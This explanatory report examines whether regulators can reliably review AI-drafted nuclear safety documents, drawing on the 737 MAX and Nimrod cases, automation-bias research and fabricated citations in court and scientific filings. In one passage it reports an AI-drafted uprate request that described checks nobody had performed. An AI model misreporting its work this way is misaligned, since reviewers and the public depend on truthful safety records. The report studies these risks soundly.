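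The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new flight-control software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose back down. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

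The FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020), the FAA first gave Boeing responsibility for 28 of 87 certification plans, the documents that set out how the company will show compliance. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 plans.

During the same period Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The early version worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees per activation. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements did not. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

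Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds, and Boeing classed the outcome as catastrophic. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House of Representatives' transportation committee, 2020) found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this.

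#### What the inquiries said about staffing

An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. Boeing's documents had never presented the system as a whole. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, while about 1,500 people at Boeing worked on delegated tasks. The panel urged the FAA to review whether the office had enough experienced engineers.

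The House committee put less weight on staff numbers. It described "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, but it also said that Boeing's staff were under pressure to keep costs down and stay on schedule, and that the company hid important facts. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the employees who acted for the FAA reported perceiving potential undue pressure. The committee also gave examples of FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists, where hiring more specialists would not have helped.

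A committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the system more favorably. It reported in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound, and that the MAX would not necessarily have been safer if the FAA had treated it as an entirely new aircraft. That may be true, since FAA engineers working from the same incomplete documents might have missed the same problem. But an FAA engineer who had kept responsibility for MCAS would have had more reason to ask for an updated analysis when the design changed, and more chances to hear about the change from colleagues in flight testing.

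Congress tightened the delegation rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and it faces limits on delegating the review of new safety-critical features until it has examined how they work. The second rule would have required the agency to understand MCAS before letting Boeing approve it.

The NRC has no comparable group of company employees who sign findings for it. It plans to reuse the Department of Energy's safety reviews, which is a milder form of delegation because the Department is another public body. But the Department also promotes the reactors it authorises, and a design can change between the two reviews, as MCAS did between its early description and its final form.

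### No measurements at a nuclear regulator

No published study appears to measure how nuclear reviewers' workload affects the quality of their reviews, at the NRC or elsewhere. The drug, patent and restaurant data also predate AI drafting, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat such a comparison with AI-written submissions.

The NRC's billing records show how long staff spend on each case, but the quality of their decisions is harder to measure. A researcher could count licence amendments that later needed correction, but there may be too few to show a difference. Suppose that 2 per cent of careful reviews and 4 per cent of hurried ones let through a mistake that someone later discovers. A researcher who compared 200 of each, slightly more amendments in total than the NRC now completes in a year, would find about four mistakes in the careful group and eight in the hurried one. Even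 if hurrying made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

A better test would give two teams the same old application, with known errors in it, and give one team half as many hours to review it. That would take a lot of specialist time, which an overloaded agency is unlikely to spare.

### From patents to reactors

The restaurant study is the least relevant to a reactor review, because an engineer who reads a chapter badly late in the afternoon can reread it the next morning, and a supervisor will also read the evaluation. The effect of an earlier good impression is more likely to apply to reactor reviews, since reviewers work with the same company for a year or more.

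Drug reviews are a closer match, because specialists from several fields spend months on one large application and have to finish by a fixed date. But the statistics on them are also the most disputed. Approvals clearly peak before the deadline, so it's reasonable to expect NRC decisions to bunch up in the same way. It's still unclear whether decisions made in that rush are less safe.

The patent study has the most convincing design, but its numbers don't transfer to reactor reviews. A single patent examiner decides each case in a few dozen hours at most, and many applications could go either way. Few reactor reviews end in refusal, so a loss of scrutiny would show up mainly as questions that staff never asked and calculations they never repeated. The order in which reviewers drop tasks probably does transfer. Engineers short of time would have similar reasons to skip searching and cross-checking,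 accept the applicant's account and stay within their own chapter of the safety case.

The review of a new reactor has protections that patent examination lacks, including audits, several specialists and sometimes an advisory committee. Reviews of licence amendments have fewer of these protections. One or a few reviewers handle a typical request in a limited number of hours, often with similar requests from other plants to refer to, so their work is much more like a patent examiner's. The patent findings are therefore a stronger warning about routine changes to old plants, where the backlog is already growing, than about the first review of a new reactor.

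## How likely is a reviewer to find an error in a well-written AI draft?

Suppose a safety analysis report contains 10,000 checkable statements, such as a pressure, a valve's closing time or a test result, and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks 5 per cent of the statements at random and notices 80 per cent of the errors she meets. She has a 4 per cent chance (0.05 × 0.8) of finding any given error and about a 44 per cent chance (0.96²⁰) of finding none of the 20. If a backlog forces her to halve the sample, the chance of finding none rises to about 67 per cent.

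The table shows what happens when either number changes.

| Statements checked | Errors noticed when met | Chance of finding a given error | Chance of finding none of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 19% |
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 44% |
| 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1% | 82% |

The numbers are invented, and a real reviewer would concentrate on the riskiest claims. But a reviewer who notices half as many of the errors she reads does as badly as one who checks half as many statements. Managers are less likely to discover the first problem, because they can record how many statements a reviewer checked but not how many errors she read without noticing.

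A reviewer who finds no errors also learns less than she might think. Suppose she thinks the report is equally likely to contain 5 errors or 20, and then checks 5 per cent of it. If it contains 5 errors, she would find none about 82 per cent of the time. If she finds none, she should still put the chance of 20 errors at about 35 per cent.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could lower the 80 per cent. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of it in 2011, mostly from healthcare and aviation. Goddard's doctoral thesis gives the detailed results and combines four medical experiments that were similar enough to pool. When the computer was wrong, clinicians who used it made the wrong decision 54 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for those who worked without it. After weighting the experiments, Goddard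 put the increase in risk at 26 per cent, with a margin of error from 11 to 44 per cent.

One of the four experiments was close to document checking, with nurses looking for mistakes in orders for children's drug infusions. Although the nurses preferred the computer-generated orders, they missed 38 of 72 mistakes in those and 29 of 72 in the handwritten ones. On its own, that difference could be due to chance.

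Other studies recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a computer. In 6 to 11 per cent of cases, the clinicians replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The tools could still be worth having. In one of these studies, the share of correct answers rose from 29 to 50 per cent overall, even though 7 per cent of answers changed from correct to wrong.

More recent experiments have produced similar results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts had AI advice when they estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, and corrected a mistake in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

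The effect was much bigger in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers had faked the product and made 12 of its 40 later suggestions wrong, so these figures don't predict how radiologists would do with a real one.

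Language models can mislead experts too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a leading model gave them wrong advice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer missed small but important errors. A clearer display helped them find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. It also made them more confident, which is a bad result for a regulator if accuracy does not improve.

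Professional reviewers may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. It was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work, and stronger among people recruited online who had little reason to care about the answer. Nuclear reviewers know their subject and take their work seriously, but they may also be overloaded. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency about automation arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention.

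Unlike a doctor with a computer's advice, an NRC reviewer is reading a company's claims and may not know that AI wrote them. If she does know, she may become more suspicious. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on overloaded human review, cites experiments in which people judged a text less accurate when it carried an AI label, whether or not it was true. But general suspicion doesn't help her decide which of 10,000 statements to doubt.

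Automation bias probably matters more among the applicant's own engineers, who know that a tool wrote the draft and have to correct it. If the draft contains 100 errors and they catch 80 per cent, 20 reach the regulator. That number doubles to 40 if they come to trust the tool and catch only 60 per cent.

### Rare errors

In the invented report, 2 statements in 1,000 are wrong. Errors are therefore rarer than breast cancers in North American screening, which occur in three or four of every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. People are bad at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. Searchers missed the target 7 per cent of the time when it was present in half the images, and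 30 per cent of the time when it was present in 1 per cent of them.

Training does not remove the effect, which researchers have found in radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Danger does not help much either, since drivers also miss rare hazards that could kill them (*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*). Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including slowing people's answers and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also caused more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

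If the same thing happens with documents, a more accurate drafting tool will leave errors that are individually harder to catch, but fewer can still survive in total. Suppose the applicant's engineers check all 10,000 statements and miss errors at the rates Wolfe found. If the tool gets half the statements wrong, 350 errors remain after checking. If it gets 1 per cent wrong, 30 remain, even though each error is more than four times as likely to be missed.

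The advantage disappears only if people's attention declines as fast as the tool improves. If the tool halved the errors from 100 to 50 but engineers went from missing 30 per cent to missing 60 per cent, perhaps because they stopped opening the source documents, they would still miss 30 errors. Naito also points out that total failures can rise even as accuracy improves, if the volume of documents grows faster than the error rate falls. Naito argues this rather than measuring it, but the point applies to a regulator that expects more and longer submissions.

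It is uncertain how far the search experiments apply to reading. Comparing every number with its source is a different task from scanning an image, and an engineer who does it should be less vulnerable. The experiments are a better guide to an engineer who reads a chapter and waits for something to look wrong.

### When careless work looks careful

When the same people analyse a problem and write it up, haste tends to show in both. A reviewer who finds mixed units, an unfinished paragraph or a table that contradicts the text has reason to wonder whether the calculation was also rushed. This sign is unreliable, since some excellent engineers write badly, but using it takes no extra effort.

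Visibly careless writing can be very useful to a reviewer. Suppose a report has 10,000 statements and 20 errors, and 15 of those errors are among 1,000 statements that one rushed team wrote in a visibly careless way. If the reviewer spends half of her 500 checks on those statements and half on the other 9,000, her chance of finding no errors falls from 44 per cent to about 3 per cent. If a language model then rewrites the whole report in one smooth style, the errors remain but she can no longer tell where to concentrate her checks, and the chance returns to 44 per cent.

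Fluent text may also be more persuasive in itself. Naito cites research showing that people tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to read. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. The wrong leak limit in the Idaho draft appeared in a fluent, assured sentence.

Scientific papers provide some evidence on how well visible carelessness still points to hidden errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles that do not exist. Typing errors and gaps in the databases had always left some references unmatched, so the researchers counted only the increase since language models came into wide use. The rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times as high among manuscripts that arXiv's moderators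 rejected as among those they accepted. The moderators do not systematically check references, so they were probably reacting to other signs of carelessness in the same papers.

But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of the fabricated references got past the moderators. The fabricated references were also spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references could not be matched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half could not be matched rose by 0.1 points. Most of the affected papers therefore had mainly genuine references, which gave readers little reason to suspect the others.

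An obvious mistake can also make people more careful for a while. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said that finding a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. As tools improve, people will get fewer such reminders.

### What professional checking has let through

A fabricated citation is one of the easiest errors to detect, because a reviewer only has to check whether the cited work exists. Lawyers have nevertheless filed many of them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, which had reached 2,334 cases by November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check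 AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In Britain, a separate count of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

We can't calculate an error rate from these totals. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and nobody has counted the filings in which lawyers used AI without trouble. Charlotin considers the number of cases modest.

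Even a corrected brief can contain errors. In a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer responsible admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, Brinsa adds. In another case, a corrected brief contained further fake cases, according to *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026).

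Someone who knows that a document contains fabrications has every reason to check the rest of it. The lawyers did not do so even under a judge's scrutiny, which suggests that a regulator should be wary of assuming that a chapter has been fully checked because it has been corrected. In Delaware, the defendants again pointed out the remaining errors. Opposing lawyers are paid to find fault with a brief, but most licence amendments have no such opponent.

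Consultants and scientists have had the same trouble. In June 2026, a report on AI by the accounting firm KPMG was found to contain hallucinations (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*). Zhao and colleagues mention fabricated content in government policy reports. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and found that 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references were still there after review by editors and referees. According to Naito, about one in 20 papers accepted at two leading computer science conferences in 2025, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had at least two references that were probably fake.

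The journal figures show what happens to errors that nobody has a clear duty to check. Referees are usually unpaid, few of them see it as their job to look up every reference, and a false reference often has no effect on a paper's result. The 85 per cent figure is therefore not a sound estimate of how often a nuclear specialist would miss a wrong leak limit. However, a long safety analysis report is likely to contain many statements that nobody has a clear duty to check.

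Fake citations are also becoming less common. Charlotin logged 462 court cases involving them in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline largely to better AI. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55 per cent of the citations from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, were fake, and found that recent models rarely invented any.

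The remaining errors are harder to find. Hicks describes tests of AI-written legal briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments or conceded points unnecessarily. Software can check whether a case exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. The equivalent in a reactor application would be a correct citation of a real calculation that was done for an earlier version of the design. A reviewer may confirm that the document exists and think she has verified the claim.

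### Faster checks and human mistakes

AI drafts can also make the reviewer's job easier. If the draft cites the document and page that support each statement, she spends less time searching. Suppose this cuts the average check from six minutes to three. In the 50 hours that 500 checks used to take, she can do 1,000, and her chance of finding none of the 20 errors falls from 44 to 19 per cent. She would lose that whole gain only if she also became half as likely to notice an error.

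Some evidence suggests that people are more careful when checking is easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise describes research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when it took less work to verify. An AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone.

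A page reference is probably more useful to a reviewer than a paragraph of justification, provided she opens the page. Consistent terms and units also help her check the draft, because she can compare two chapters without first working out whether they describe the same valve. Good citations help least with omissions, since a missing hazard has no reference to follow.

People also make mistakes when they write. Goddard cites a general human error rate of 0.5 to 1 per cent for any given task. At that rate, a person would make 50 to 100 errors in 10,000 statements before anyone checked them, so the invented report, with 20 errors, would be quite good. The rate depends heavily on the task and on what counts as an error. For example, researchers recorded errors in 7.56 per cent of appointments at ten English general practices.

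For AI, the best large-scale figures again concern references. In August 2025, fabricated references made up about 0.2 per cent of all references in biology preprints, 0.4 per cent on arXiv and 1.9 per cent on SSRN, a site for social science papers. These rates are for finished papers, which the writers had a chance to check, and they are in addition to ordinary human slips. Rates fell sharply as the number of authors grew, which may be because more people read the draft. If so, a small reactor company that relies on AI because it has few engineers would be at a disadvantage.

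None of these rates can substitute for the missing count of errors in safety analysis reports. Counting those errors would be harder than counting fake references, because a leak limit can be right for one revision of a design and wrong for the next. The people counting would need to know the plant almost as well as its designers.

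## What was wrong with safety cases before AI, and does AI drafting make it worse?

A safety case can contain few mistakes and still fail if its writers never seriously asked whether the system was safe. This happened long before language models could write safety cases. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet's safety case had been completed only the year before.

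### The Nimrod safety case

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the accident for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped inside again, where it met a pipe full of hot air. The overflow valve and the pipe were both working as designed, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, so the danger was in the design. The manufacturer had fitted the pipe in about 1969 and permanent refuelling equipment 20 years later.

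BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

According to the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards in the safety case the ministry paid for "open", with work still to do, and 30 per cent "unclassified", with no risk rating. Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team did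 not read them carefully and later rated H73 as "tolerable".

Where the safety case did discuss the fire risk, much of what it stated was false. The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors, and the last column of the table suggests how someone could have found each one.

| What the safety case stated | What was true | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The compartment around the pipe had fire detection and suppression | It had neither | Check the drawings or look inside |
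| The pipe was in use only when the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight | Ask the crews |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places | Inspect an aircraft |
| Leaks from fuel couplings were improbable, at one in a million flying hours | There were about 30 a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006 | Read the maintenance records |

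None of these checks needed advanced analysis. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". That record was also weak statistical evidence, because by 2004 the permanent refuelling equipment had been in service for only about 15 years. If the equipment had a 2 per cent chance of causing a fatal fire in the fleet each year, the fleet would still have had about a 74 per cent chance (0.98¹⁵) of going 15 years without one.

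The people who flew and repaired the Nimrods could have corrected most of the errors. But in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference that nobody at the aircraft's base had worked on the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. Anyone who wanted to read all of it had to use one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

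Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were too long, partly because consultants padded them to justify their invoices and give them a "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some were drawn almost entirely from decades-old design documents, so they described the aircraft as designed and ignored how it had aged. A senior railway inspector had made a similar criticism to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

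Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, and told the conference that they were "invaluable" when people used them properly. He recommended that the services write their own, keep them short, give maintainers and crews a major part in the work and call them "risk cases". The Nimrod file itself gives this view some support. The hazard analysis correctly listed the hot pipe as a hazard, but the people responsible signed off the work without resolving it.

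### Arguing for a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is more fundamental than careless work. She studied safety cases while advising the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, because many people were proposing them as the remedy. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) argued against adopting a safety case regime in the United States. Her first objection in a mailing-list thread (Leveson, 2014) about *The Next Accident Awaits* is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and discount evidence against it.

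An engineer asked to show that a containment is safe will gather the leak tests it passed and stop when there are enough. An engineer asked to find out how it could become unsafe will ask when those tests took place, and may discover that they all came just after the valves had been serviced. Both can be honest and competent, but they search differently because the first was given the conclusion in advance. According to research cited in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this confirmation bias.

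The bias can survive in a finished argument as a fallacy, a step that looks like reasoning but does not support the conclusion. William Greenwell and colleagues examined three real safety arguments, two about European air traffic and one about a Swiss nuclear waste store. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) uses the faulty reasoning they found to build a list of fallacies for reviewers to look for, including circular arguments and the omission of key evidence.

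A safety case for a containment might justify the low leak limit by the quality of the valves, and then justify the quality of the valves by the low leak limit. A reader may not notice that the argument is circular if the two statements are 200 pages apart. Three documents are too few to show how common these faults are, but all three were written by specialists and dealt with serious hazards, so expertise evidently does not always prevent such faults.

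### What defenders of safety cases reply

Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who helped to develop the British and Australian offshore regimes, accepts that confirmation bias is a real problem. His answer, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, is that a capable regulator must challenge the safety case rigorously, and he complains that Leveson gives this too little attention. He also says she gives no source for her claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He argues that prescriptive rules have the same weakness, since they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe.

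These are fair points, though Wilkinson was defending a system he had helped to build. His main evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that British safety case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Writing a safety case made some companies think about their operations in a structured way for the first time. But Vectra was reviewing perceived benefits, and companies that have spent heavily on a safety case have some reason to believe it helped. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, concede in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that there is little empirical evidence of what the documents achieve.

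Wilkinson's reply also depends on the regulator having time to challenge each document. If that challenge is what keeps confirmation bias in check, the bias will do more damage when the regulator has less time. An American agency that has lost about a sixth of its staff while its backlog grows is poorly placed to provide that challenge.

#### Assurance 2.0

Another answer is to change how people write the argument. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a Californian research institute, have developed a method called Assurance 2.0. Writers who use it must search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. "The valves leak more a year after servicing" is a defeater for the claim about the containment. The writers must then show that the defeater is wrong, change the design or the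 claim to address it, or record it as a remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable. The argument is good enough when they can justify believing that no further defeater would change the decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want writers to weigh evidence by how well it separates a true claim from a false one. The usual measure compares two probabilities:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose a safety case claims that the containment stays within its leak limit all year. If the claim is true, a test just after servicing has a 99 per cent chance of a pass. If it is false, the test may still have a 90 per cent chance of a pass, because the valves are at their best that day. The ratio of those two chances is only 1.1, so a pass should raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50 per cent to about 52 per cent. A test just before the next servicing might have a 99 per cent chance of a pass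 if the claim is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. A pass on that test should raise the reader's confidence from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. The safety case would report both results in the same words, that the containment passed.

This addresses Leveson's objection more directly than trust in the regulator does, because it requires the writers to attack their own argument. The conflict of interest remains, though, since the same company still chooses which defeaters to pursue and when to stop. A team that believes its aircraft is "safe anyway" can fill a table with weak defeaters and dismiss them all. The method also takes more effort than an ordinary safety case, and there is no accident record yet to show whether it improves safety.

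### Writing as a way to understand

The case against AI drafting starts from the benefit that Vectra described. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that people who create a nuclear risk must understand and control it, and that they gain this understanding by working through the hazards, comparing possible designs and writing down their reasons. The licensing documents record that work. If a language model produces them, the regulator receives them without any assurance that the work was done.

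Guerra and Khlaaf illustrate the danger with two prompts from a Microsoft presentation about nuclear licensing. One asks the model to describe an image from a plant's renewal application, and the other gives it a table of permits and asks for a similar one for a project in Pennsylvania. They object that anyone who needs this help is not qualified to work on a licence. That is a lot to infer from a sales demonstration, which has to make sense to people who are not engineers. The second prompt is more troubling because it asks the model to base one project's document on another's. When researchers did this with a real plant's uprate request, the draft reported checks that nobody had done.

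The argument is strong on what a safety case is for, and is consistent with British regulation on that point. It is weaker on how people come to understand a plant. Humans wrote every word of the Nimrod safety case, but almost nobody learned anything from it, because the writers did not operate the aircraft and the operators did not see the document. Writing a safety case therefore does not guarantee understanding, and it may not always be necessary for understanding either. An engineer who has spent six months analysing accidents in a containment will still know the results if software puts them into the NRC's chapter format.

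Bloomfield's *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025) distinguishes three situations. "Assurance case" is a broader term that covers safety cases. Sometimes the struggle makes the case better because it helps people understand the system. Sometimes people produce a good case despite the struggle, because the effort went on things like awkward tools and formatting. And sometimes they struggle and the case is still bad. AI could safely remove the wasted effort, but if it also removes the effort that leads to understanding, the owners may understand their system less even though the document looks better.

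For the containment, converting references to the regulator's format is almost entirely a chore, while an engineer has to think through whether the safety analysis may rely on water sprays during a power cut. Much of the work falls in between. Looking up the date of a leak test is dull, but the engineer who does it may notice that the test came a day after the valves were serviced. Bloomfield also notes that "editorial issues can lead to Eureka moments". A company can't tell in advance which tasks are useful if some of the useful ones look exactly like clerical work.

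No one has directly measured how much understanding is lost. Researchers could have two teams prepare the same chapter, one by hand and one from an AI draft, and then ask both what would happen if a valve failed or the design changed. If the teams did equally well, Guerra and Khlaaf's main objection would be much weaker. Without such a test, their argument is a plausible prediction that fits what companies reported to Vectra.

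### Would AI have repeated the Nimrod mistakes?

The Nimrod errors give a rough idea of what AI changes. The claim about fuel leaks is the most hopeful example. A tool that could search the maintenance records would have found that leaks happened far more often than the claimed once in a million flying hours, since software is better than bored people at comparing a claim with thousands of log entries. The tool might also have found that the drawings showed no fire suppression around the pipe.

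The poor insulation is different, because someone had to look at an aircraft to find it. If nobody had recorded the gaps, a model working from the files would have repeated that the pipe was insulated. The crews' habit of using the pipe throughout the flight might have been described in a manual, or known only to them. Drafting from documents is very close to the "archaeology" that Haddon-Cave criticised, and a retrieval system speeds it up without requiring anyone to inspect an aircraft.

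Retrieval could also make confirmation bias worse, because the software looks for passages that resemble the writer's request. A request for evidence that the containment meets its leak limit will tend to bring up passages about meeting leak limits. A technician's note that a valve "needed two attempts to seat" shares few words with the request and may rank too low to reach the model. A person searching for supporting evidence has the same bias, but may come across the note while leafing through the file. This follows from how retrieval works, but no experiment seems to have measured it in safety cases. An applicant that wanted to find such evidence could easily ask for evidence against each claim as well.

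Of the faults in older safety cases, AI is most likely to worsen excessive length. Consultants who padded those documents had to spend hours doing it, and their customers had to pay for that time. A language model can add another hundred pages with almost no time or money. It can shorten a document just as easily, so the outcome depends on whether the applicant thinks a longer document will impress the regulator.

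Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, identified another warning sign in a 2008 article that Haddon-Cave recommended to everyone who writes safety cases. As the Military Aviation Authority's manual summarises it, organisations should worry when every safety case in a field starts to look the same, because the writers may be forcing a new system into an argument that someone has already accepted. Models that imitate approved applications will make such similarity normal, even among good applications, so reviewers would no longer be able to treat it as a sign of thoughtless work.

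But AI might help with two of the old complaints. Haddon-Cave objected to outsourcing safety cases to consultants who knew little about operating the aircraft. If AI does most of the writing, a small team of maintainers and crew might be able to produce the safety case themselves, which is much closer to what he recommended. Kelly complained of safety cases that sat on a shelf after approval. One reason they do is that updating them takes a lot of work, which AI could reduce by listing every claim that depends on a part when engineers change that part.

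### Can a language model write a safety argument?

The discussion so far assumes that the AI can produce a competent argument. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman, looked for evidence of that in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). They found 14 works on using language models with assurance cases. Only three were conference papers, and the rest were four workshop papers, four preprints, two theses and a position paper. Seven works proposed using models to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters and four to translate arguments into formal logic. Some proposed more than one use.

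Eight of the 14 papers included a study of how well the models performed. In four, the researchers quizzed the model, for example on how many kinds of element a standard diagram has. Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers are in online manuals, so a good score shows little more than that the model has absorbed the manuals. It may still write a poor safety case.

In six studies, the researchers checked whether a model could reproduce what people had already written. One group asked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and the model fully matched more than half of those that people had found. This is a more demanding test, but the examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen the answers. The examples were also small and academic, and they barely mention the several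 long technical standards under which a real aircraft needs evidence.

Graydon and Lehman therefore concluded that there was no evidence of an ability "that generalizes to full safety arguments for any domain". The absence of evidence in these studies does not show that models lack the ability. Most of the work also dates from 2024 or earlier, when models were much weaker.

#### Newer tests

Bloomfield and his colleagues ran their own trial on material closer to real practice, using 285 claims from real safety cases with identifying details removed. They asked Google's Gemini Pro to reduce each claim to a subject, a verb and an object that a logic program could process. The model then turned each result back into English, and the team compared it with the original claim.

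| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning changed or lost | 36 | 13% |

If that 13 per cent rate applied independently to each claim, an argument with 20 claims would have about a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.87²⁰) of containing at least one with a changed meaning. Qualifications were often lost, such as the words "necessary to support safe operations" in one claim. This was partly because a complicated sentence does not fit into the format's three slots. Bloomfield expected clearer instructions and a richer format to help.

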